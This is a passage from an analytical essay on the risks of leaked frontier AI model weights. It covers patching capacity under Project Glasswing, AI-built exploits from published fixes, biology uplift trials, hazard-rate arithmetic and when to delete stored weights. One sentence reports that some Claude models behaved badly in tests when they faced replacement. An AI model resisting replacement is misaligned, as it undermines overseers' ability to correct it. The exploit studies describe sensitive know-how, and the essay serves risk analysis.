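If open-weight models are close behind, a leak adds at most four months of exposure here, no matter how long the defence takes. The leak does far more damage when the defence is slow and other developers would have held back. Even then, the added exposure ends when the defence is ready, so the leak adds permanent risk only if no adequate defence ever arrives.

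The calculation assumes that the leak does not change how fast defenders work. The leak might speed them up by causing alarm or by giving the model to defenders the developer had left out. However, defenders may be less free than criminals to use a stolen model. A hospital's lawyers, for example, may not let its staff run it.

Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders who had prepared for the abilities found in testing would then be underprepared.

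### Resilience or restriction

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over government restrictions on which models companies can release. They consider a restriction more "extraordinary" the more it responds to harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause them and bypasses normal lawmaking.

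Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue that restricting an AI capability has large downsides and gains little time. Nuclear controls were partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to capable closed ones. If this delays attackers by only a few months, they think preparing for the capability should come first.

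They also argue that restriction is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One leak, or one breakthrough that makes training cheaper, could suddenly defeat it and leave a society that had relied on it with few other defences. Defences spread across thousands of organisations are less likely to fail all at once.

One argument for defences relies on the history of computer security. When worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and released fixes more efficiently. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person can match have been freely available for years. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

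Some defences take longer to put in place than the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. A hospital, for example, may need years to replace its equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this point. They say that the arrival of worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended today. They also describe the US government as bad at the legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires. This weakness is a good reason to start early, but it also makes the work less likely to be finished in time.

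Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strong against trying to keep a capability scarce forever, but much weaker as a reason to neglect the security of a dangerous model's weights. Protecting the weights from theft is hardly extraordinary by their definition, because most of the burden falls on the company that built the model. It also gives defenders more time to build the resilience they want.

### Finding flaws with the attacker's model

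Defenders have their best chance in software because they can run the same model as the attacker. A fixed model can find only a limited number of flaws in a fixed program, so in principle the developers could find and repair all of them first.

Mozilla came close to this ideal with the 271 Firefox flaws mentioned earlier. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that a single release fixed all of them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.) Heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI* quotes Mozilla as saying "The defects are finite", but notes that it is not yet clear whether AI can find them all.

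Each version of a program has a finite number of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones as they write more code. On average, the number of open flaws equals the number added per year times the number of years each stays open. If programmers add 20 flaws a year that the leaked model could find, and each stays open for six months, attackers have about ten to choose from at any time. If the programmers run the model before every release and catch nine tenths of the new flaws, attackers have about one. The harm from a leaked model that does not improve should therefore fall a long way, provided that somebody checks the code and repairs it promptly.

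### Project Glasswing and the flaw ledger

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, shows how hard it is to fix flaws as fast as a model finds them. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, reports flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain it, and tracks them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger as of November 2, 2026, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the reported flaws.

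The true share of reported flaws that have been patched is higher. Anthropic's dashboard for the same day (2026) lists 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects, of which maintainers had patched 629, or about 12 percent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

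Even the higher figure leaves 4,458 reported flaws without a known fix. If maintainers made all 629 repairs in the seven months after Glasswing began, they fixed about 90 a month, and the rest would take another four years at that pace. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports are recent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between September 8 and November 2, but that only 15 more entries were marked as fixed in that time.

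The main obstacle is human attention. Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November 2, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models find. Poireault writes that the company has therefore sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. This moves much of the checking to the maintainers.

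The reports vary in quality. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, with nine still undecided. One project can't establish the general error rate. The two results also aren't directly comparable, because the firms' figure covers only the findings they checked and includes real bugs that maintainers may see no need to fix.

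Maintainers have more work to do than attackers, even when both use the same model. An attacker would also have to sort through the model's false alarms, but could stop after finding one flaw they could exploit. Maintainers have to deal with every report, and each fix must leave the rest of the program working.

VulnCheck is more sceptical of the danger, reporting that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This suggests that many of the flaws are little use to attackers, but it doesn't show what attackers would have done with a leaked copy of Mythos Preview, since they had no model as good for most of the period covered. VulnCheck also misreads the growing number of duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out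 to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own.

### Between a published fix and a protected user

A fix can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. In their experiment, the Epoch AI one mentioned earlier, GLM-5.3 turned fixes into working exploits for six Firefox versions.

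The researchers imitated an unsophisticated attacker and gave the model, GLM-5.3, only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The versions came out between September 17 and October 26. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards interfered. The cost of each attack excludes preparation, and the whole project on Firefox cost more than $100,000. A real attacker would also need to do some of that preparation, but only once.

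Firefox and Google's Chrome now send out updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update and reaches users in the next, an attacker who needs two days to work out how to exploit the flaw has five days to use it. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*), but this evidently did not close the gap between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Ament and colleagues recommend releasing fixes faster still and keeping them private until they are ready to ship.

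Companies that do not publish their source code are also at risk, because a capable model can build an attack from a fix without seeing the original code. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, the model built complete attacks from eight of them. It also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, but the two tests differed, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

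Some of the results are encouraging for defenders. The same methods failed against Chrome after the researchers spent about $100,000 trying, though they warn that a better model might succeed. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past its other protections. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on October 27. A defender with several layers of protection can stop an attack without repairing every flaw. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

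### Computers that get fixes late or never

Firefox installs its updates automatically, but many organisations have to test a fix before they install it, and some have nobody assigned to do so. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that the rating agency Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

The WannaCry attack described earlier shows the harm such delays can cause. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers because too many people had not installed the fix.

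Software that its maker no longer supports gets no routine fixes. A later version may share some of its code, so a fix for the new version can reveal a flaw that will remain unfixed in the old one. Unless the owner disconnects the machine, puts other protections around it or replaces it, a model leaked in 2026 could still find a way in through that flaw in 2036.

Premise 5 is therefore false for a well-maintained browser, because defenders can take weeks or months to repair most of the flaws a fixed model finds. It can hold for many years for an old machine in a school or a water plant. It would hold permanently for software as a whole only if owners kept such machines connected forever. That is unlikely, but they could keep them connected long enough for a leak to do a great deal of harm.

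### What controlled studies show about biology

In biology, the size of the threat depends on whether a model can help someone do practical work. Toner thought the adaptation buffer for this had already begun when OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Two controlled studies have since measured how much models help novices, one in a laboratory and one on computers.

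In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models, which were frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks representing the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training, but no one taught them the techniques.

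Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. The models may still have helped with individual steps. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

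The results for tasks done on a computer were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help available.

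Part of the explanation for the contrast is probably that a model can supply knowledge but not practical skill, but the models in the laboratory trial also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original study counted 56 people in the group with models as having made the right choices at an important planning step, but the new analysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could work. Twelve of them succeeded in the laboratory, a success rate of 41 percent rather than the 21 percent based on the original count.

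The higher rate may overstate the benefit of good advice, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and answered badly written questions better. A model leaked today could therefore help a novice more than the trial suggests. The difficulty of laboratory work still protects the public to some extent, but part of the protection measured in 2025 came from model errors that developers have since corrected.

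### Why nobody can patch the human body

No one can repair the human body's weaknesses with an update, as they can with software. Vaccines and drugs can help people resist a disease, but somebody has to develop, test and manufacture them, then deliver them to one person after another.

Better AI can speed up vaccine design much more easily than the steps that follow. Researchers must wait to see whether vaccinated people stay healthy, factories need time to make doses, and the immune system takes days or weeks to respond. A vaccine may also protect against only one pathogen, so preparing for one threat may leave people exposed to another.

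Covid-19 shows how long it can take to develop and distribute a defence, even with an enormous effort. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. In early December, almost eleven months later, Britain authorised the first vaccine to have completed large trials. By then, official counts had reached about 1.5 million deaths worldwide. A year later, only a little over half the world's population had received a dose.

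### Defences that can be ready beforehand

Because treatment is slow, defenders have to do more before an attack and in its first days. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so defenders can target those requirements without controlling AI.

One such defence is DNA-synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance, because it keeps people from getting something they need for an attack. It works best if every supplier does it, since a customer turned away by one company can try another. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls.

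Early detection becomes important if prevention fails. If the number of infections doubles every three and a half days, an outbreak discovered two weeks sooner is one sixteenth the size. Health authorities then have fewer people to isolate and treat and more time to develop a vaccine, but detection reduces the harm only if they act on the warning.

Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. Defenders can prepare these without knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose. Toner stresses that these are illustrations from someone who is not a biosecurity expert.

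These measures could greatly reduce the harm from a leaked model, even though the human body would remain vulnerable. Premise 5 is therefore not certain in biology either, but it is more plausible there than in software. If a country starts building factories and stockpiles only after a leak, they may not protect anyone for years. Most of the measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so a government has good reason to pay for them even if it doubts a dangerous model will ever leak.

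## Adding up the risk over time

The product *A* × *q* × *L* gives the expected harm in a single year, but people can keep using a leaked model for decades. The total expected harm from a leak is the sum over those years, so it depends on how long the danger lasts as much as on how large it is at the start.

### The hazard rate and the cumulative chance

The hazard rate, *h*(*t*), is the chance per year that a given kind of harm occurs at time *t*, if it has not occurred yet. For a rare catastrophe it is roughly *A* × *q*. One serious attempt every ten years, with a 5 percent chance of success, gives a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year.

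At that rate, the chance of getting through any one year without the catastrophe is 99.5 percent. The chance of getting through 20 years is 0.995 to the power of 20, or 90.5 percent, which leaves a 9.5 percent chance that it happens at some point. Dividing time into ever shorter intervals gives a formula that also works when the hazard rate changes:

*P*(*T*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*)

*P*(*T*) is the chance that the harm has occurred by time *T*, and the integral is the area under the hazard rate from the leak to *T*. For harms that can happen repeatedly, such as attacks on hospitals, the integral gives the expected number of events. Multiplying that number by *L* gives the expected loss.

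### Three totals from the same starting rate

The numbers in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured the hazard rate of a leaked model. In each row, the leak creates a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year on the first day.

| What happens after the leak | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 20 years | Chance ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard rate never changes | 0.5% | 9.5% | Near certainty |
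| Defences halve it every three years | 0.45% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| An equal open-weight model appears after six months, and only the time before it counts | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

In the second row, later years add almost nothing to the risk. The third row gives the part of the risk due to the leak. The absolute risk remains after six months because people can then cause the same harm with the open-weight model. If the hazard rate stayed constant, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years would be 9.5 percent with the leak and 9.3 percent without it. The difference is slightly under 0.25 points because some of the early catastrophes would have happened later anyway.

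The spread comes almost entirely from how long the risk lasts. The first row covers 20 years at the full rate, and the third covers half a year. A rate that halves every three years adds up to about 4.3 years at the full rate, even over an unlimited period. If the rate halved every ten years instead, the eventual total would be about 7 percent.

The hazard rate might also stop falling. Suppose that a tenth of the initial rate comes from targets that nobody ever protects, while defences halve the rest every three years. The cumulative chance is then 2.9 percent after 20 years and 6.7 percent after a century, and it keeps growing. So the conclusion in line 6 of the argument is true if even a small part of the hazard is permanent, though the yearly risk may be tiny.

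The hazard rate could also rise instead of falling, because cheaper hardware will let more people run the leaked model, and some of them may want to misuse it. If the rate started at 0.5 percent a year and doubled every five years, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years would be 42 percent.

### Why yearly figures miss most of the danger

All these scenarios except the six-month one look nearly the same in an assessment of only the first year. Such an assessment captures about a twentieth of the 20-year risk if the hazard rate is constant, and about a fifth if defences halve the rate every three years.

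Current quantitative models of AI misuse mostly use yearly figures. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate *A* × *q* × *L* for each type of attack, then subtract the harm that attackers would have done without AI. They adjust the result with an exposure multiplier, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public service. Restricted access lowers the multiplier, and open weights can raise it.

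For cyberattacks, they estimate that a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They stress that many of the inputs are their own assumptions. The multiplier changes the yearly harm but not the number of years, which is a larger problem for judging a leak. Suppose two models each cause $1 billion of expected harm a year and nothing reduces this rate. A hosted model that its developer withdraws after sixteen months, the median on OpenRouter, causes about $1.3 billion in total, while a leaked one causes $20 billion over 20 years.

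SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine more detailed models, which break cyberattacks into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. These models also estimate damage over a year, and they assume that defences stay as they are, which is a reasonable simplification for one year but not for twenty.

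The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that small increases in risk from successive model releases can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable, and advises developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. The same reasoning applies to a single model over successive years.

Company risk reports are also tied to a date. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events up to July 15, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. The blogger praises the company's report for estimating both the total risk and the part that Anthropic adds, but finds it odd that its core threats exclude cyberattacks. Such a report can show whether today's protections are adequate, but estimating the harm from a theft would also require forecasting how long the stolen copy would stay dangerous.

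A yearly risk can be converted into a total when the risk lasts for a limited time, as it does for a nuclear reactor. American regulators use a benchmark of at most one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. A reactor that just met this benchmark and ran for 40 years would have about a 0.4 percent chance of such an accident. The same calculation cannot give a total for a leaked model, because there is no set date when the risk ends.

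### Discounting future harm

Economists usually give less weight to costs that arrive later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, $100 of damage in 20 years counts as about $55 today. In the first row of the table, this rate reduces the 20-year risk from 9.5 percent to the equivalent of a 7.2 percent chance of an immediate catastrophe. With no time limit, the risk falls from near certainty to the equivalent of about 14 percent. In the second row, the 2.1 percent risk falls only to 1.9 percent, because most of the danger comes early. The choice of discount rate therefore matters most to people who think the danger will last.

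Discounting financial losses makes sense because a government can invest money now and have more to spend on repairs later, and because future people may be richer. These reasons are much weaker for deaths, which are the main concern with a biological weapon. A death in 2046 is as bad as a death today, so an analyst could reasonably discount financial losses without discounting deaths.

Doubt about whether a distant harm will happen belongs in the hazard rate, *h*(*t*), though analysts also use a discount rate to reflect it. If a future vaccine might make a weapon harmless, *h*(*t*) should already be lower in later years, so raising the discount rate as well would count the vaccine twice.

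### Why the hazard rate is so hard to estimate

No hazardous model has publicly leaked, so the nearest evidence is the record of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to govern such models, notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. It is evidence, but very weak evidence, because LLaMA leaked less than four years ago. If the chance of a catastrophe since then had been 0.5 percent a year, there would have been a 98 percent chance of seeing none. At 20 percent a year, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 47 percent. Ruling out a rate of 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 600 years without a catastrophe. The record so far is also not a fair test, because for most of that time the models were too weak.

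Another approach is to estimate the chance of success at each step of an attack and multiply the estimates, as Anterola and colleagues do for cyberattacks. Small errors then grow quickly. If each step of a five-step attack is estimated to have a 50 percent chance of success, the estimate for the whole attack is about 3 percent. If the true chance per step is 60 percent, the attack succeeds almost 8 percent of the time.

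Even the harm from ordinary cybercrime is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate, because many victims don't report the crime and the FBI doesn't cover the whole world. Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

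When data are this scarce, analysts have to rely on expert judgement. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that researchers do not know how far to trust such judgements for frontier AI. They also warn that a single number can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

One way to show the uncertainty is to calculate the total risk separately for each plausible rate. Suppose one expert puts the hazard rate at 0.05 percent a year, another puts it at 5 percent, and both estimates seem equally credible. The chance of a catastrophe within 20 years is then about 1 percent under the first estimate and 63 percent under the second, and the average is 32 percent. Nearly all of that average comes from the second estimate, so finding out whether it is right matters far more than refining the first.

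Comparisons between scenarios are more reliable than the totals. For any low starting hazard rate, a constant rate produces between four and five times as much risk over 20 years as one that halves every three years. A government can therefore learn much about the value of faster defences without knowing the size of the original danger.

### The value of being able to decide later

Estimates of the danger should improve as researchers run more trials and see how well defences work. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until then "option value". Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions about natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain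 future benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which settles its use in both periods, or preserve it now and decide again later. By the second period the planner has learned what each use is worth. The option value is

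E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁])

where *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing the land, and E means the average over everything the planner might learn. The first term is the average result of learning first and then picking the better use. The second is the result of picking the use that looks better on average today. The difference is never negative, because a planner who has learned more can always still make the original choice.

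The same calculation works for publishing a model. Suppose a model is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and open release would bring a net benefit of $60 million if it is harmless and a net loss of $40 million if it is dangerous. Releasing it today is worth $10 million on average. A developer that waits until the answer is known will release the model only if it is harmless, which is worth $30 million on average. The option value of waiting is therefore $20 million, and immediate release makes sense only if a year or two of earlier access is worth more than that.

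The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more. A deliberate release meets all three, because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot withdraw a published one.

A leak doesn't fit as well because nobody chooses it, so there is no decision to postpone. But after a leak, the developer can no longer decide later whether to release the model. In the example, a leak makes the model public whether or not it is harmless, so the average result is $10 million instead of $30 million. The leak costs $20 million even though open release would have been beneficial on average.

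That $20 million is the expected loss from a 50% chance of losing $40 million. The benefits of a harmless model do not offset it, because the developer could have provided them by releasing the model later. So when a government estimates the cost of a theft, it should not subtract the general benefits of open-weight models. It also should not add option value to the expected harm, because in this case they are the same loss.

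Option value also affects the timing of security spending. If a developer spends too much this year, it wastes some money and can cut the budget next year. If it spends too little and someone steals the model, a larger budget next year will not undo the theft. This is a reason to spend heavily at first, while nobody knows how dangerous the model is. However, the economists' proof covers all-or-nothing choices and does not always apply to decisions about how much to spend. Waiting also loses its value if another company publishes an equal model first.

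### The expected loss from theft

The expected loss from theft is *p* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that somebody steals the model and *H* is the cumulative harm that the theft would add. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and that the chance of theft is 2 percent a year. The three rows of the earlier table then give very different values for security:

| What happens after the theft | *H* over 20 years | Expected loss per year of guarding the model |
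|---|---|---|
| The hazard rate never changes | $9.5 billion | $190 million |
| Defences halve it every three years | $2.1 billion | $42 million |
| An equal open-weight model appears after six months | $0.25 billion | $5 million |

A security measure that halved the chance of theft would be worth up to $95 million a year in the first case, but only $2.5 million in the last. Premises 4 and 5 alone change the value of security almost fortyfold. These figures also assume that the thief's copy becomes public or reaches someone who will misuse it.

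Retiring the model does not reduce *H*, and the cumulative chance of theft keeps rising while the file is in storage. A 1 percent annual chance adds up to 18 percent over 20 years. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should keep protecting a model until they publish or delete its weights.

The developer can ease its security once openly available models match the stored one, or once defences have made it harmless. For hacking, this could happen before the developer retires the model, since open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview in roughly five to seven months. A model that is dangerous in biology may need protection for decades after it stops earning money. Long-term storage is therefore mainly a problem for biology, unless developers of open-weight models start to limit hacking capabilities too.

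Some models need this protection even though they were never sold as products. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. A thief could still use such a model, but it has no sales to justify spending on its security.

### Keeping old models or deleting them

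Deleting a model's weights eliminates the chance of future theft if the developer finds every backup and every copy on its partners' servers. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included deletion as a last resort. The policy set security requirements for storing a dangerous model as well as for offering it to customers. If the company could not meet them at once, it could keep the weights on an isolated network that met them. If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". It expected this to happen rarely, if ever.

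The required security was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most company insiders. It did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic, on the grounds that the model should not add much to what they could already do. When Anthropic tested whether a model might become dangerous with better tools or training, it allowed for theft "in the months following testing", but a thief who took the model from storage years later would have much better tools. The policy did call for checking whether new tests were needed once six months of improved techniques had accumulated, which would help if Anthropic applied it to retired models. Anthropic has since replaced the policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, so the deletion clause is better read as a precedent than as a current promise.

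In November 2025, however, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. If Model 2 counts as being in significant internal use, Anthropic will have to guard its weights for that long.

Anthropic gave several reasons for preserving its old models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn from them. In tests, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement, and the company hoped that preserving them would make this less likely. It also raised the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. Finally, it wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", an option-value argument. Neither deletion nor theft can be undone, so the same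 reasoning supports both keeping the file and protecting it.

The commitment does not explain how Anthropic will guard the stored weights or what it will do if a model proves too dangerous to keep. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on January 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A retired model should be easier to protect than one in use, because no customer needs it to be online. The developer can encrypt the file, disconnect it from every network and require several people to cooperate to open it. But Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again, which would mean putting the weights back on working servers.

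Whether deletion is worthwhile depends on the size of *H*. Suppose good storage lowers the chance of theft to 0.1 percent a year. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and defences halve the hazard rate every three years, the expected loss is about $2 million a year, and an archive for researchers could easily be worth that. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the hazard rate never falls, the expected loss is almost $1 billion a year, and deletion is the better choice unless the old model is extraordinarily valuable.

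A stored model may also outlast its owner. If the owner went bankrupt, creditors might want to sell the weights, perhaps to a buyer with much weaker security. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company, and suggests arranging for others to take over any weights that are still unsafe to release. The new holder would have to pay to protect them, possibly for decades, without any income from the model.

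## Judging new models once a dangerous one is public

A leak also affects how developers judge new models. Before a company releases a model, it estimates how much danger the model would add, given what people can already get. If a model that helps with biological weapons is on the open internet, an equally capable new one may appear to add almost no danger.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total chance or expected amount of harm, whatever its source. Marginal risk is the part that one model adds to a baseline, the state of the world chosen for comparison. If a new model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.5 percent to 0.55 percent, the absolute risk after its release is 0.55 percent and the marginal risk is 0.05 percentage points.

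Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open-weight models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much they increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that explains a dangerous procedure adds little risk if a search engine finds the same explanation. The researchers looked at seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not made this comparison clearly. They thought this helped explain why people disagreed so strongly about open models, since the studies had covered different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

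Marginal risk is also easier to measure. A comparison can be useful even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Other industries make such comparisons too. One principle of European transport regulation is that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

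Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved. A baseline of web search changes slowly, but one that includes other AI models can change several times a year, or within a day if a model leaks.

### Baselines with and without modern AI

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate two baselines that companies often confuse. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about specifying which baseline they used.

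The difference matters most after a leak. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year without modern AI and 0.2 percent with today's open-weight models. A company has a new model that would raise the chance to 0.55 percent if released without safeguards, and its policy forbids any release that adds more than 0.1 percentage points. Then another company's model leaks and raises the chance to 0.5 percent.

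| Baseline | Risk the new model adds before the leak | Risk the new model adds after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI | 0.45 points | 0.45 points |
| Post-AI | 0.35 points | 0.05 points |

With a post-AI baseline, the new model is far over the limit before the leak and well under it afterwards, even though the model is the same and releasing it leaves the world with a 0.55 percent risk in both cases.

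In hacking, a leak would distort the comparison for only a matter of months, because open-weight models would have raised the post-AI baseline to the same level by then anyway. In biology, open-weight models might take much longer to reach that level, and until they did, the leaked model could set the baseline for every release.

### How ten acceptable releases add up

A post-AI baseline can let the total risk grow substantially even without a leak. Suppose a release passes if it adds no more than 10 percent to the current risk. If ten releases in a row each add the full 10 percent, they all pass, but the risk rises to about 2.6 times its original level. If the company had measured every release against the original level, the second would have failed, because the first two together add 21 percent.

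A leak makes this worse because the limit does not apply to leaks. If a leak triples the risk halfway through the series, each later release may add 10 percent to a risk that is already three times as high. After all ten releases, the risk can be almost eight times its original level without any company breaking the rule.

Williams and colleagues call the slow version of this problem a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow. In both versions, the least responsible developer can set the standard for everyone. A careful company with worse security than the others could also set the standard if its model leaked.

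### Company rules on rivals' models

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which describe how they handle severe risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks explicitly or implicitly allowed for comparison with competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Meta's rule was the most sensitive to a leak. A model reached Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Once a model capable of causing that scenario had leaked, it would be hard to argue that the scenario depended on any later model.

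The rules at the other three companies are more detailed. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The rule dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) writes that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

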